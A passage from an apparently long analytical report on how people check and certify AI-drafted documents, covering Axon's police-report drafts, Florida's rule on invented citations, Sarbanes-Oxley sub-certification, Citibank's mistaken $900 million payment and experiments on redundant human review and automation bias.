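Axon changed the product, and its guide describes a setting, planned for December 2025, that saves the AI's original text before the officer edits it. The setting is off by default. Axon says this avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. A California department that leaves the setting off must save its drafts another way or it will break the law. A second setting deletes each draft when the department deletes the footage it was based on. Using this setting would also break the law if the department keeps reports longer than footage, and Axon advises such departments not to use it.

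Axon doesn't offer the saved-draft feature outside the United States. Australian police, who already buy its Tasers and cameras, are next in line for its AI report-writing tool, according to Sainsbury (2026) in *AI and the police. Axon's phantom officers and a vanishing audit trail*. Under the current terms, they would get the tool without the saved draft.

Comparing a saved draft with the final report shows what the officer changed. A supervisor could use the comparison to find officers who repeatedly sign drafts without changing them. But an error the officer missed appears in both versions, so the comparison mostly reveals mistakes that have already been fixed. The audit trail identifies the recording, but a reader still has to check the unchanged passages against it to find the remaining errors. If 90% of the text is unchanged, the reader has to check nearly the whole report.

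The comparison can also assign a sentence to the wrong author. Officers can type or dictate details for Draft One to include before it generates the narrative, and they can produce a draft without any recording. Axon logs that an officer added notes but doesn't store them. A false statement in the AI's first draft may therefore have come from the officer.

The defendant, who was at the incident and may know that a sentence is false, has the most reason to make the comparison. By law, the agency must keep the draft but doesn't have to send it to the defence. A defence lawyer can learn from the notice on the report that a draft exists, and can ask for it. But if the defendant pleads guilty within days, the draft may go unread.

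### Errors in AI-drafted police reports

Nobody has published how often officers catch errors when they review Draft One's drafts. The evidence consists of individual mistakes, customers' impressions and studies that mainly measured time. The criminologists Fradella and White summarize the research as showing that AI can introduce errors even when officers review the reports. In Heber City, Utah, an AI-drafted report said an officer had turned into a frog, an error that made headlines but that any reader would have caught. *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (Cushing, 2026) cites the case against the company.

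Unsupported inferences are more dangerous because they sound reasonable. At a California Assembly hearing, a doctor described an AI system for medical notes that recorded an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites the case to show that such systems do more than transcribe. A prosecutor reading a police report with a similar inference would have no hint that anything was wrong.

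The same committee cites a randomised trial by Ian Adams and colleagues, published in 2024, which covered 85 officers and 755 reports. It found no measurable difference in the time officers spent on reports with and without AI. The committee suggests that reviewing and editing the draft may use up the time that AI saves. Spending the time this way would be reasonable if the reports became more accurate, but a trial of writing speed can't show whether they did.

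The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, says customers report that Axon's product does worse with long interviews, pursuits and traffic accidents, and in noisy places. Knowing this could help reviewers more than a label does. A supervisor who can check only one report in ten could start with reports from those situations.

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse any police narrative that AI helped to produce, EFF reports. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in their narratives, according to Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, found that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use such tools and that the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution. A refusal like King County's protects prosecutors only if officers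 admit to using AI, because an unlabeled AI-assisted narrative may look like any other.

### Court filings: from disclosure to certification

Judges faced this problem first with lawyers and later with their own clerks. In the spring of 2023, two New York lawyers had to explain a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Judge Brantley Starr, in Texas, then ordered lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. In June, Judge Michael Baylson, in Pennsylvania, required lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they had verified every citation. Judge Stephen Vaden, of the US Court of International Trade, required lawyers to name the program and identify the specific passages it had drafted.

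Other courts followed with their own rules, and by early 2026 several of Florida's judicial circuits had adopted orders on disclosure and certification. On 28 May, the Supreme Court of Florida replaced these orders in *In re Amendments* (2026). It called them reasonable but said they had created a patchwork of duties. It amended Rule 2.515, which sets out what people vouch for when they sign a court document. Every signer, including people without a lawyer, now represents that the legal authorities in the document "exist and are accurately cited." Florida's lower courts may no longer require anyone to disclose AI use or to certify accuracy in some other form.

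Disclosure is useful because it lets a busy reader decide where to look. Suppose a court receives 100 filings with 20 citations each, and a clerk has time to check 200 of the 2,000 citations. Lawyers used AI for ten of the filings, which contain 18 of the 20 invented cases. The clerk checks the filings with a disclosure first, then checks citations from the rest at random if time remains.

| Who discloses AI use | Invented cases the clerk finds, on average |
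|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.0 |
| All ten AI users | 18.0 |
| Five of the ten, whose filings contain 9 invented cases | 9.6 |
| The five most careful, whose filings contain 3 | 3.9 |

The last row may be the most realistic, because a lawyer who skips the citation check is also likely to skip the disclosure. In that row, the clerk still finds about twice as many invented cases as without labels. The advantage shrinks as AI use spreads. If 90 of the 100 lawyers use AI and all disclose it, and the 20 invented cases are spread evenly over their filings, the clerk finds 2.2, hardly more than by checking at random.

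An invented case breaks Florida's rule whether a chatbot, a paralegal or the lawyer made it up, so lawyers who use AI carefully and would disclose it are no worse off than those who keep quiet. The duty also falls on someone who can check the document before it reaches the court, which a judge's clerk cannot do. National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) describes the rule as a restatement of lawyers' pre-AI duty to verify the authorities they cite.

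Signers vouch only "to the best of" their knowledge that there are good grounds for a document, but the new clause on authorities has no such qualification. A lawyer who honestly believed that a case existed has therefore still made a false representation if it does not. The same would apply to the Florida lawyer who said he had corrected his draft but filed the wrong version. Judges can choose whether to impose a penalty and must hear the signer first, so they may take such explanations into account. Penalties range from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal of the case.

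The clause also covers only the authorities that a filing cites, not misstated facts, wrong figures or precedents that the lawyer left out. It is less clear whether a real case that doesn't support the point is "accurately cited", and judges will probably have to decide. Most of the errors in Judge Wingate's order would fall outside such a clause. The rule governs what people file with the courts, not what judges issue, though Florida's courts can still regulate how their own staff use AI.

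The certification does not help the reader choose what to check, because every filing now has the same one. It can reduce errors only by making signers check more. They already had a duty to check their filings when the invented cases appeared, and the new clause states that duty explicitly and adds penalties. Nobody has yet counted invented citations in Florida filings before and after the change, though the study would be fairly simple.

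The Supreme Court of Florida adopted the amendment without asking for comments first and gave the public 75 days to send them afterwards. Lawyers had to follow the rule from 15 June, eight weeks before the comment period ended on 11 August.

### An exemption for reviewed text in Europe

A California police report must carry its AI notice however carefully the officer has checked it, but the European Union's AI Act exempts some reviewed texts from disclosure. Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires organisations to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

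The exemption makes sense if the label is meant to warn readers that nobody has checked the text. It also avoids stigmatising a ministry that uses AI to draft a report and then checks it line by line. But the article sets no minimum detection rate or reading time, and a reader of an unlabelled text can't tell whether a person wrote it, an expert checked it against its sources or an official skimmed it. The exemption therefore depends on the quality of human review, which automation bias weakens. The article also doesn't help the signer of an internal memo, because the labelling duty covers only published text.

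### Whether labels make people find errors

A mark helps a signer directly only if people who see it find more errors. The best-known experiments on AI labels measured belief and trust instead. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two online experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they carried an AI label, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labeling a headline false. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article without supervision.

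A reviewer who reacted this way would become equally suspicious of correct and incorrect sentences. That could still be useful if it made the reviewer open the sources. A reviewer who only read the page more sceptically might catch more errors but would also raise false alarms.

Labels may not even make readers suspicious of longer texts. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave a third group no label. The messages shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Although most participants believed the labels, the labels made no significant difference to that shift or to how accurate people thought the messages were. A policy memo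 is more like these messages than like a headline, so labeling it as AI-written may do little to change how a minister reads it.

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not, and trusted those exposed by someone else least. An aide who expects nobody to find out therefore has a reason to keep quiet, which may be part of why Swedish members of parliament did not disclose their AI-assisted motions. An office that wants honest labels could require the same disclosure from everyone and make clear that using AI carries no penalty.

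None of these experiments asked people to find the errors in a document. To test whether marking helps them do that, researchers could plant plausible errors in an AI draft and vary only whether it has no mark, a label at the top or marked passages. For now, leaders have better reason to use labels to choose which documents to audit than to expect labels to make anyone read more carefully.

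## Executives certifying accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the US Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires chief executives of listed companies to certify their accounts. Florida's lawyers can look up whether the cases they cite exist, but the chief executive of a large company could not recheck, line by line in a year, accounts that thousands of employees helped to produce. Companies responded by having lower-level managers sign for their own parts of the accounts. A minister could likewise have staff sign for parts of a long AI-drafted report, but only some of those signatures would be backed by any checking.

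### What the two executives sign

Section 302 of the Act requires a signed statement from both the chief executive and the finance chief of every company that files quarterly and annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies’ Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the rule that put the section into effect, prohibits them from changing the wording or having anyone else sign for them.

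Each officer states that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, omits no material fact needed to keep it from being misleading, and fairly presents the company's finances. They accept responsibility for the company's disclosure controls, the procedures that carry information from around the company to the people who write the report. They state that they designed these procedures to bring them material information and have recently evaluated whether the procedures work. They also state that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the financial controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or others with a significant role in those controls.

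Accounts can follow every accounting rule and still fail to present the company fairly. The SEC takes "fair presentation" to include the choice of accounting policies and any extra disclosure that investors need for an accurate picture. A leader who signs AI drafts could use the same standard, because a policy paper can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead by leaving out a study that contradicts its conclusion.

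The words "based on his or her knowledge" protect an honest executive who signs accounts containing an error that nobody reported, but they also tempt executives to stay uninformed. When the SEC ordered similar sworn statements from the largest companies in the summer of 2002, the lawyer Boris Feldman wrote a guide for his clients that included the question "Am I better off if I know nothing?" He answered that staying ignorant would be imprudent, although the literal wording might justify it (CNN Money, 2002). Ignorance is a weaker defence under Section 302, because the statements about controls carry no such qualifier. An executive who arranged to hear nothing could hardly claim to have designed procedures that bring material information to senior management. The SEC can also act against a company for inadequate procedures even if its report turns out to be right.

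Section 906 requires a second, shorter certification and attaches criminal penalties to it. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short of the requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer did so willfully, the limits are 20 years and $5 million. An honest mistake, even a careless one, is not a crime under the section. But American courts can treat an officer who deliberately avoided the truth as having known it.

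The duty to maintain and evaluate controls matters more for honest executives than for those who lie, because honest executives might otherwise never ask how a figure reached them. CNN Money's columnist dismissed the 2002 order as grandstanding because executives were already liable for misleading statements in reports they signed, which is a fair point about those who lie.

### From the business unit to the chief executive

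The SEC let companies devise their own procedures but recommended that they form a committee to decide what a report must disclose. Most companies have added sub-certification, in which subordinates sign statements that the executives rely on when making their own certifications.

At a hypothetical machinery company, the controller's office at headquarters, which runs the company's accounting, sends a form to the manager of the French branch after the branch closes its books for the quarter. She confirms that her staff followed the financial controls and lists anything the accounts don't yet show, such as a large customer who is about to cancel an order. The head of the European division reads her form along with those from other branches, asks about anything unusual and signs for the division. The controller collects the divisional forms and passes any concerns to the disclosure committee,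 which may change the draft report. The finance chief and the chief executive then sign the certifications that the company files.

A branch manager can confirm things that nobody at headquarters could, such as whether a machine left the warehouse before the quarter ended. Her superiors can add to this by noticing that two branches have booked the same sale or by asking why one branch's returns have doubled. A division head who only confirms that every branch returned its certification form learns nothing new about the accounts, so that signature gives no added assurance to anyone who relies on it.

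EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports a survey that the accounting firm ran with the Society for Corporate Governance in late 2025. It covered 102 companies, nearly all of them publicly traded, and 92% use sub-certification. Half have between 11 and 30 people sign, and a quarter have more than 50. The signers include top executives other than the chief executive and finance chief at 71% of the companies, and senior vice presidents at 66%. Only half of the companies ask the people who own particular controls to sign, and only 9% ask managers. At many companies, the chain of sign-offs therefore seems to start well above the people who prepared the figures.

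The forms are also quite general. At 68% of the companies, every signer gets the same form, so the heads of tax and personnel answer identical questions. The most common item, on 85% of forms, is a confirmation that the signer complied with internal controls. Only 3% of companies ask whether anyone used AI to prepare the information.

About 79% send the forms out after the reporting period ends, and most want them back within two weeks. According to EY, this timing lets signers consider the whole period and mention late events. But the books are often nearly closed by then, so a manager who finds a problem has little time to trace it and some reason to ignore it.

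Sub-certification results do not always reach the people who could act on them. In some form, 62% of companies report them to the audit committee, though often only the exceptions, and 44% run sub-certification separately from the disclosure committee. About a third have no formal process for looking into a concern that a signer raises. Many respondents said the forms had rarely or never produced a concern, but the survey can't show whether the accounts were already in good shape or the signers weren't looking. One respondent said the process prompts conversations and edits to draft disclosures even when nobody files a formal concern. A company could test whether signers are looking by planting a wrong figure in one unit's draft and seeing whether the form comes back with a correction.

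### Share prices, accounting quality and prosecutions

In June 2002 the SEC ordered executives at 947 companies to certify their accounts under oath, most of them by 14 August (Griffin, 2003). The order let researchers test whether certification gave investors new information. If it did, share prices should have moved when executives signed, or when the deadline passed and some had not. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found neither effect in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, and concluded that certification had no value for investors. Haslem's explanation was that the market had already sorted the good companies from the bad (Florida State University, 2007).

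Griffin and Lont disputed this. Most companies that missed the deadline were merely late, so they hardly differed from those that met it, and some companies announced earnings on the very days the other study tested. Griffin and Lont instead measured how far prices moved in either direction, compared with the same companies in earlier years. Prices moved more than usual around the order, the passage of the Act and the first certifications, which they attributed to uncertainty about what the new duties would cost. These moves don't show that investors trusted the accounts more. The summer was also unusual, and WorldCom had revealed its fraud two days before the order took effect.

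Shares of the 42 bank holding companies under the order rose by an average of 0.3 to 0.6% more than expected on the day of certification. Most of the gain came from banks that certified early, and it varied with how hard a bank's assets are for outsiders to judge. An executive's certification may therefore give investors some information when they can see little for themselves.

This evidence concerns what investors learned. Requiring a signature can make someone check the accounts even if it tells investors nothing new, but the 2002 order offers only a hint about whether it did. Griffin and Lont note that the first certifications did not lead to a large number of corrected accounts. One reason for caution is that HealthSouth, a hospital company, certified its accounts that August during a fraud that eventually reached about $2.7 billion.

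Looking at a longer period, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies' manipulation of accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, grew until 2002 and then fell. Companies can also manage their earnings through real decisions, such as cutting research or discounting to bring sales forward, which auditors find harder to fault. This practice declined before the Act and rose after it. The fall in manipulated estimates is encouraging, but it can't all be credited to certification. The same Act created a new regulator for auditors, required auditors to examine companies' financial controls and strengthened audit committees. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had also just collapsed, which gave other auditors a reason to be stricter. Because certification soon applied to every listed company, researchers have no lasting comparison group of similar companies without it.

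Criminal cases over false certifications have been rare, and the best known shows how much the knowledge requirement matters. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act's certification provisions. Former finance chiefs who had pleaded guilty testified that he knew about the fraud. He denied it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later, a judge in a shareholders' lawsuit, who needed less certainty than a criminal jury, found him responsible and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. There may be few prosecutions because few executives knowingly sign false accounts, or because prosecutors can seldom prove what an executive knew. The number of prosecutions is little evidence of how often executives sign carelessly, since section 906 doesn't punish that.

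Certifications also take time that people could spend on other checks. Zito (2020) writes in *SOX302 Certifications* that senior managers "universally" revile them, especially at smaller companies with few staff to spare.

### When the boss has already signed

Sub-certification may even make employees less likely to report fraud. *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery* (Lowe, Pope and Samuels, 2015) describes an experiment that tested this. Participants considered a case in which a subordinate knows that a superior has committed fraud. In some versions the superior had signed a sub-certification stating there was no fraud, and in others the company had no sub-certification process. The experiment also varied whether the fraud was discovered before or after the company filed its report.

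When the superior had signed, participants felt less personal responsibility to report the fraud and were less willing to report it. The timing made no difference. The lower sense of responsibility partly explained the lower willingness, which suggests that people saw the matter as someone else's responsibility once the superior had signed.

The experiment measured intentions, and people who face a real superior may behave differently. Fraud is also harder to report than an honest mistake. A junior analyst who reports an invented citation in an AI draft accuses nobody of a crime, so the effect might be weaker there. But it might persist, because the analyst would be contradicting a unit head who has just vouched for the text. An office could reduce the risk by asking junior staff for corrections before the unit head signs, and by making it routine to withdraw a sub-certification when somebody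 finds an error.

### Certifying figures that a model produced

Companies already use AI to propose bookkeeping entries and draft commentary explaining changes in the accounts. Sampath (2026), in *When AI Writes the Number*, argues that this weakens the basis for an officer's signature, because nobody can ask a model to account for its judgment as they could ask a controller. He describes a client whose automated system approved payments that met every threshold but were based on wrong data, so the company overpaid some suppliers and underpaid others. The control checked only whether payments followed the rule, so it missed the incorrect amounts. A human approver who looked only at the threshold would have made the same mistake, so the choice of what to check was as much at fault as the automation.

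The most detailed guidance comes from COSO, a committee of five accounting and auditing associations. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) describes COSO's general framework as the one companies most often use to evaluate their financial controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) advises companies to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence. It also recommends that each AI tool have a named owner with the authority to change it, that the person who configures the tool not also approve its output, and that important outputs cite their sources.

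COSO's distinction between relying and not relying on AI is the most useful part for sub-certification. In its example, an AI matches bookkeeping entries to the documents that support them. A manager who approves the entries after seeing only the AI's matches is relying on it, while one who repeats the matching, for all the entries or a sample, is not. If a company relies on the AI, COSO wants it to keep the prompt, the settings, the model version and a record of how it handled exceptions. Repeating the matching would help the manager notice an error before signing, whereas these records only help an investigator reconstruct it later. COSO's advice isn't binding, and it includes no measurement of how many errors these controls catch.

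The SEC has not added rules of its own. Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant there, said on 4 June 2026 that AI was changing too fast for prescriptive guidance (Ho, 2026, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). He said the staff might issue reminders instead, and listed questions for companies to ask themselves, including whether managers know what AI their outside suppliers use, whether they can trust the data that goes into it, and whether they keep track of tools that employees adopt on their own. A chief executive who can't answer these questions will struggle to say honestly that the company's disclosure controls work, yet almost none of the sub-certification forms in EY's survey would collect the answers.

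Executives may soon certify accounts less often, because in May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-year report, Form 10-S. The form would carry the same kinds of disclosure for a six-month period, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026), and the law firm SRFC notes that officers would still have to sign both certifications. Counting the annual report, they would certify twice a year instead of four times. The plan was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented professors' view that the SEC overstates the plan's benefits. Officers would have more time for each certification, but a branch manager would have to vouch for events up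 to six months old.

### A cascade for an AI-drafted policy report

Company accounts have protections that a policy report lacks. Outside auditors examine them, bank balances have to agree with the books, and shareholders can sue. If a ministry adopted sub-certification without these protections, it would have to rely more on the signatures to ensure that a report was accurate.

Suppose a language model drafts a 60-page report recommending a subsidy for insulating rented homes. An official can truthfully sign for each part of the report only after doing the check listed for it in the last column.

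| Part of the report | Who could sign | What they would have had to check |
|---|---|---|
| Figures on existing homes | Statistician who holds the data | Every figure against the dataset, including its year and definition |
| Review of research | Analyst who knows the field | Every claim against the study cited, and a separate search for studies the draft leaves out |
| Cost estimate | Economist who reran the calculation | The inputs and formulas, and whether the text quotes the right scenario |
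| Legal powers | Ministry lawyer | Every provision cited, and whether other laws conflict with it |
| Summary of consultation responses | Official who read responses | A random sample of responses against the summary |
| Executive summary and recommendation | Lead author | Every sentence against the section it condenses, and the proposal against the minister's instructions |

If the report makes 300 factual claims and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 25 hours. No minister has that much time for one report, but six officials can each find the roughly four hours needed to check and sign for a share of it. This is the best argument for a cascade. The ministry loses this advantage if it follows the most common corporate practice and sends one general form to senior people, who could sign it in five minutes without opening a source.

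The consultation summary is the hardest part to certify. If 4,000 people responded and only the model read all the responses, no official can truthfully state that the summary is accurate. An official could state that they compared it with 200 randomly chosen responses and found three objections that it omits. On every form in the cascade, signers could likewise record what they checked instead of what they believe. Scrushy's trial showed how hard it is to prove that someone knew a statement was false. It is much easier to show that an analyst who claims to have opened 40 studies did not, for instance by asking them for the passage that supports a particular claim.

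At three points, the chain would contain signatures but no actual check. The first is the completeness of the research review, if the analyst checks the studies that the model chose but never searches for others. The second is text that belongs to no unit, such as the executive summary. It might state that the subsidy pays for itself in six years, when the economist's table gives six years only under the most favourable assumptions and eleven otherwise. The economist has truthfully certified the table, but the summary is still misleading, and nobody will catch this unless the lead author compares the two. The third is any text that the model rewrites after the units have signed, because their certifications refer to the earlier version.

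Suppose 20 of the 300 claims are wrong and the six officials find 12 of them. If a director and then the minister sign because the forms are complete, the other eight errors remain. If the director's office instead checks 30 claims at random, which takes two and a half hours, the sample has a 57% chance of including at least one of the eight. Finding one would tell the office whose certification to doubt. The minister could then truthfully certify that they read the summary, chose the policy it recommends, and saw who checked each part and what the director's sample found.

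## Several approvers in a row: Citibank's mistaken $900 million payment

In a certification cascade, each official vouches for a different part of the work, but banks more often have several people approve the same thing. Under a four-eyes rule, which banks call maker-checker, one employee enters a payment and another checks and releases it. Citigroup offers this to business customers as Dual Approval, mainly to protect against fraud, since a scammer who tricks one employee still has to get past another. The second approver also has to catch honest mistakes. On 11 August 2020, Citigroup's subsidiary Citibank had three people approve a payment and still sent out almost $900 million by accident.

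### Three people with one wrong belief

Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. That day it intended to send them about $7.8 million in interest. Judge Jesse Furman described what went wrong in a February 2021 ruling. Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, and the bank's loan software, Flexcube, could not easily pay the interest this triggered. Staff therefore entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They meant to keep the principal, the borrowed sum, inside the bank by diverting it to an internal "wash account".

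To do this they had to enter the wash account in three fields, "front", "fund" and "principal". The maker, who worked for a contractor in India, filled in only "principal". The checker, who worked for the same contractor, passed the entry to a Citibank manager in Delaware, who approved it and noted that the principal was going to the wash account. All three believed that the one field was enough, although the bank's written instructions said otherwise. Flexcube then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the staff expected the interest to leave, and the warning did not state an amount.

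Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money along with the interest. The maker noticed the mistake while reviewing transactions the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, and an appeals court reversed him on 8 September 2022, partly because the lenders should have recognized the mistake from numerous "red flags", according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). The article identifies five publicly reported transfers of this kind since 2014, each for hundreds of millions of dollars.

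The checker and the manager each compared the entry with their own idea of a correct one, and it matched. Nothing in this account suggests that either was lazy. Ten more approvers with the same training would have passed the payment too. To catch the error, the manager would have needed to ask a different question, such as how much money was about to leave the bank, which all three knew should be about $7.8 million.

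A later mistake at the same bank shows how much the question matters. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times. A payments employee and the official assigned to check the transaction before it went through both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the payment was posted. The bank reversed the payment several hours later. The third employee may have been no more careful than the other two, but was looking at the balances, where $81 trillion is hard to overlook.

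### When each checker relies on the other

Layers of review can also fail because of social loafing, the tendency of people to try less hard when they share responsibility for a result. Psychologists first measured it in physical tasks, where people pulled less hard on a rope or clapped more quietly in a group than alone. In an approval chain, the maker may be careless because a checker will look at the work, and the checker may skim it because the maker is known to be good.

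Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, tested this with people who supervised a machine, in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants did several jobs at once, modelled on the control room of a chemical plant and similar to those Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had used in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. One job was to cross-check the decisions of an automated process that occasionally failed. Some participants did this alone and others shared it with a partner. Cymek told some pairs that only their joint result would count, and others that each member would receive feedback on their own performance afterwards.

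When pairs were judged only on their joint result, each member made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than a person working alone. Together, the two found no more failures than one person did. When paired participants expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and the pairs found more failures than individuals. An earlier experiment with a similar design, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that people with a partner checked less and that expecting feedback reduced the effect.

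A second person can still help even if working together reduces each person's effort by 25%. If two reviewers would each find 40% of the errors alone, but loafing cuts this to 30% each, they still find 51% between them, provided their misses are independent. That is more than one diligent reviewer would find. With the same loss of effort, the pair has no advantage only if each reviewer would have found about 89% or more of the errors alone. So Cymek's lone participants were probably finding nearly all the failures, or the partners were missing the same ones, unless the experiment was too small to detect a modest advantage. Drafts with many subtle errors leave more for a second reader to find, even if that reader makes slightly less effort.

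### Whether to show the second checker the first one's verdict

In most offices, people check work one after another. A memo often goes up through a ministry with the names of everyone who has already cleared it, so the last reader knows that the earlier ones found nothing wrong. Researchers call a check "blinded" if the second checker can't see the first one's findings.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises two experiments in which Cymek and Dietrich Manzey compared the two arrangements in 2022. Participants checked the quality of chemical products while doing two other jobs. In the blinded experiment, neither the first nor the second checker worked less than people who checked alone. In the other experiment, the second checkers saw the verdicts of a partner who was almost always right. They checked considerably less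 and missed more of the defects this partner had overlooked. They didn't put the effort they saved into their other jobs. Even so, pairs found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

Cymek then repeated the comparison with a single task that resembled checking mammograms for breast cancer. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, which appeared in only one image in ten, hidden in visual noise among decoy Fs. They had to uncover each image with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of it they looked at and for how long. The blinded experiment had 60 participants and the other had 57.

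In the unblinded experiment, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner, but Cymek had scripted them. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, which left nine letters for the second inspector to find without help.

| Share of letters found | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden (all images) | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
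| Marks visible (last quarter only) | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |

The pairs clearly outperformed individuals both times, and the differences between individual inspectors were too small to distinguish from chance. But second inspectors who saw marks spent less time on each image than first inspectors did, 7.0 seconds compared with 8.9. They also raised fewer false alarms, an average of 0.4 over the whole experiment compared with 3.8.

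Cymek concludes that neither arrangement was clearly better for the pair. That is a fair reading of the totals, but the experiment is a weak test of the choice an office faces. Cymek calculated each pair's score by combining the results of two people who had never worked together, and in the unblinded experiment the second person had seen scripted marks. The score measures what happens when the first checker's marks suddenly stop, but an office also needs to know what happens when the first checker marks some errors and overlooks others.

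The blinded inspectors found 50% and 46% of the letters. If their misses were independent, pairs should together find about 73%, and the actual pairs found 71%. Missing an E in visual noise is mostly chance, so one inspector often catches what the other misses. At Citibank, the mistake was believing that one field in Flexcube was enough, and hiding the maker's entry would not have corrected that belief. A checker who filled in the form from scratch would probably have left the same two fields alone.

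In an older study, from 1997, Conte and Jacobs had people check a text that somebody else had already reviewed. According to Cymek's summary, people spent less time and missed more errors if the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not if the first reviewer was less reliable. Cymek also describes an experiment in which participants searched ultrasound images of a copper part for cracks. Some of them heard in advance that the first inspector was very experienced, but they searched no worse than the rest, apparently because they could see that this inspector had found only 66% of the flaws. People seem to check less carefully when they have seen for themselves that the earlier check is good.

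Evidence from real workplaces is more mixed. Cymek cites mammography studies in which a second radiologist found slightly more cancers, others in which the second reading made no difference, and one in which false alarms outweighed the gain. A Dutch study compared blinded and unblinded second readings, and the blinded ones found marginally more cancers but also produced slightly more false alarms. In interviews about double-checking medicine doses, hospital staff described people feeling less responsible, skipping the check when busy and deferring to senior colleagues. A junior official checking a text that the head of the unit has already approved may do the same. Similarly, people in the sub-certification experiment were less willing to report a fraud once a superior had signed.

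### People checking after a machine

An AI can do the first review, so it matters whether people also check less carefully when a machine has checked before them. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half of them worked alone. The others saw marks that they believed came from a robot arm's earlier inspection, though the researchers had prepared them. The marks covered every defect in the first three blocks of 80 images but missed five of the 24 defects in the last block.

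Students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and those who followed the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered roughly 90% of it. They also gave similar answers when asked how hard they had tried and how responsible they felt. The researchers suspect that the students who followed the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered. If so, an office can't detect the problem by logging how long a reviewer keeps a document open, or by asking reviewers whether they were careful.

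The robot still helped. In the last block it found 19 of the 24 defects and its human partner found another 3.3, for a total of about 93% if the partner left the robot's correct marks in place. People working alone found about 80% of all defects. The result would be worse with a less capable machine that people trusted equally. Suppose a reviewer finds 85% of a draft's errors alone, but only 66% of the errors that an AI check has missed, which are roughly the students' rates. If the AI finds 80 of 100 errors, the reviewer finds 13 more, for a total of 93. If the AI finds 20, the reviewer finds 53 more, for a total of 73, which is fewer than the 85 the reviewer would find without the AI. At these rates, the AI check helps only if it finds more than about 56% of the errors.

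If an AI missed four errors in five, reviewers would probably notice and stop relying on it. They are less likely to notice a problem if the AI catches almost every misquoted source but never a missing precedent. Its visible record is excellent, so they relax, even though the errors left for them to find are the ones that require the most attention.

These results come from a small experiment with students who knew they were being studied. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the researchers say that motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback, and that only tests with skilled workers in real workplaces can show how far. A civil servant who clears thirty AI drafts a week is closer to those conditions than the students were. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo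 and colleagues, extends the idea to people who follow an AI's recommendations without analysing them, but it is a review and does not measure how often this happens.

### Doing the work twice

A second person can redo a task instead of inspecting the result. Clinical researchers have compared the two methods because they have to copy thousands of paper forms into a database. In double data entry, a second person types in the same forms and a computer lists every difference. To inspect the entries instead, one person reads them aloud while another follows along on the original form.

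Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates*, tried both on 560 forms from Japan's registry of kidney transplants. The first round of typing had produced 358 errors in 104,720 fields, or about one in 300.

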